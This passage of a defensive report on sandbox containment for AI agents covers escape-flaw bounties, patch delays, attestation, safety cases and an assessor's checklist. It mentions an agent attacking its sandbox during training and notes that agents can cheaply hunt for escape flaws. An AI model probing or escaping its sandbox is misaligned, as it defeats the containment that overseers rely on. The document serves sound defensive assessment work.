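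Researchers have claimed the top rewards. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that Vercel paid its maximum reward of $50,000 for an escape to the host, and that Google paid $250,000 for Januscape. At the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026, a researcher earned $200,000 for a flaw in VMware's ESXi hypervisor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026).

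A paid bounty shows that at least one person found a flaw and was willing to report it for that amount, but not what a criminal or a government would pay for it. A commenter quoted by Cybernews put the underground price of the Vercel flaw at $1 million, but gave no evidence.

For an AI sandbox, the cost of finding a flaw matters more than its selling price, because a capable agent can look for one itself instead of buying it. According to Clubic, the PwnEscape researchers described a three-day search that used less than $700 of model queries. That figure excludes the labour of the people who directed the work and checked the results. Even so, a $250,000 reward doesn't mean that an attacker needs anywhere near that much money.

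An unclaimed bounty is even weaker evidence. Shortly after Google's programme opened, Dark Reading's *Google opens 250k bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor* noted that nobody had submitted anything. Januscape had already been in the kernel for almost fourteen years. The programme also excluded flaws that start in QEMU, so a lack of submissions would have shown nothing about QEMU's security.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a chance π that a sandbox has a usable flaw, and a chance r that the bounty would have brought such a flaw to light. If nobody claims the reward, the chance that a flaw exists becomes

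π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

With π = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the result is 0.89, so the unclaimed bounty barely changes the estimate. With r = 0.8, the result falls to 0.64. An assessor told that a bounty is unclaimed should therefore ask how many skilled people tried, for how long, and whether the reward was large enough to justify their effort.

The value of r for old code may be rising. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, says in SC Media that a large bounty motivated one researcher to examine one neglected subsystem, while AI-assisted analysis can examine all neglected subsystems. He expects more flaws that are 10 to 15 years old to surface within 12 to 18 months.

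### Keeping the base small after launch

A trusted computing base tends to grow because each addition seems useful at the time. The flaw in Firecracker's optional PCI feature affects versions from 1.13.0 onwards, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), so users of earlier versions weren't exposed to it. Before adding a component to the list, a team should record what needs it, which properties would depend on it, and whether the job could run with less privilege.

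Removing unused interfaces also protects against flaws nobody has found yet. In May 2026 the Fragnesia flaw turned up in a Linux networking module. Amazon Linux didn't include the module, so AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists Amazon Linux as unaffected. By contrast, Krell says Januscape's code received little review for sixteen years because it served an optional feature. An operator can record which modules and devices the sandbox uses over several weeks, disable the others, and check after each update that they are still off.

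Components that remain need a record of patch delay, the time between public disclosure of a flaw and the moment the last affected machine runs the fix. AWS's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), first published on 6 May, is the company's notice about the Copy Fail kernel flaw. A week later, AWS expected to fix one version of Fargate, its container service, by 15 May, an older version by 19 May, and EMR, its data-processing service, by 20 May. These targets were 9, 13 and 14 days after the first notice, so a single company-wide figure would have hidden the differences. The actual patch delays may differ from these figures because the dates were planned and the flaw may have been public before the notice.

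A kernel fix protects a server only once the server is running it. Some of AWS's notebook servers received the corrected kernel only when their users restarted them. With attestation, the operator can date the end of the exposure to the first time every host reports the new kernel's hash.

Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* (2026) says that the fix must go into the host's kernel, so updating the guests would not have helped. A kernel's version number may not show whether it has the fix, because distributors often add fixes to older kernels. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) therefore advises administrators to check their vendor's list of fixes instead of relying on the main Linux version number.

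Patch delay gives a rough measure of exposure. If a component has f serious flaws disclosed each year and the operator takes d days to fix each one, the component has a publicly known flaw for about fd/365 of the year, provided the periods don't overlap. With four flaws a year, that is about 15 per cent of the year for a 14-day delay and about 3 per cent for a three-day delay. The estimate leaves out attacks that begin before disclosure, which a fast update can't prevent. The record should also include backup defences, as the flaw in Firecracker's jailer shows.

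Teams should repeat the listing procedure after every change to the software, settings, permissions or hardware. A builder can enforce this through attestation. Any new kernel, supervisor or policy file has a new hash, and the key server won't release keys until someone approves that hash. If approval requires an updated list, a team can't deploy the change before reviewing it. Changes to outside services, such as edits to a package proxy's permissions, need a separate trigger for the review unless those services also have attestation.

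### Containment in a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to development, including training, as well as deployment.

Containment has to be in place that early because an agent can attack its sandbox long before release, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited the incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned run on hold during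 smaller-scale training and evaluations, which were meant partly to "validate our safeguards". By September, OpenAI held that safety cases covering containment should come before further frontier training runs.

Developers should make the safety case before a run, because evidence gathered afterwards can't protect anyone during it. How much this requirement achieves depends on who judges the case. A developer that approves its own case has a strong interest in finding it adequate, and even a well-written case can omit a critical service. The containment part should therefore include the policy, the trusted components that each property depends on and the evidence for each component, in enough detail for an outsider to look for what is missing.

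### An assessor's checklist

The evidence should be about the exact configuration in use. Where possible, the assessor should be able to repeat the check or speak to someone independent who has done so.

| Question | Acceptable evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| What must the agent be unable to read, change or reach? | A written policy that names things, actions and exceptions | "The agent is isolated" |
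| Which components could break each part of the policy? | A separate list for each property, including services, administrators and the point where the list stops | One list of security products, or a reachable service that isn't on it |
| What still holds if the agent controls the kernel it runs on? | Named properties, each enforced from outside that kernel | The supervisor and its log depend on the same kernel |
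| Is the reviewed software running? | A fresh signed report, checked on another machine, that covers settings and policy files | A version number supplied by the machine itself |
| Does that software match its source code? | Independent builders obtain the attested hash, and the release is in a log that outsiders can check | Only the supplier can build or inspect it |
| What does any proof cover? | The theorem, its assumptions and a list of unproved operations | "Formally verified" with no theorem to read |
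| Who has tried to break the sandbox? | Scope, models, budgets, number of attempts, reasons for failures and a working control | An unclaimed bounty offered as proof of safety |
| How long do known flaws remain? | Disclosure and completion dates for every trusted component, including firmware | Only the date on which a supplier released its fix |
| Which unused features has the team removed? | A list of disabled modules and devices, tested after updates | Optional features left on because nobody checked |
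| What happens if the supervisor stops? | A test in which someone stopped it and the agent lost access | Traffic continues without a decision |
| What makes the team repeat its review? | Dated lists that match past changes, and a rule that blocks unapproved software | The newest list is older than the running system |

Failure in either of the first two rows is enough to stop the assessment, because without a policy and a list nobody can tell whether the other answers concern the right components. Weaknesses in the later rows require judgement. A two-week patch delay might be tolerable for an agent that edits public documentation on a machine with no secrets, but it would be hard to defend for an agent that can find kernel flaws and shares its host with other customers.
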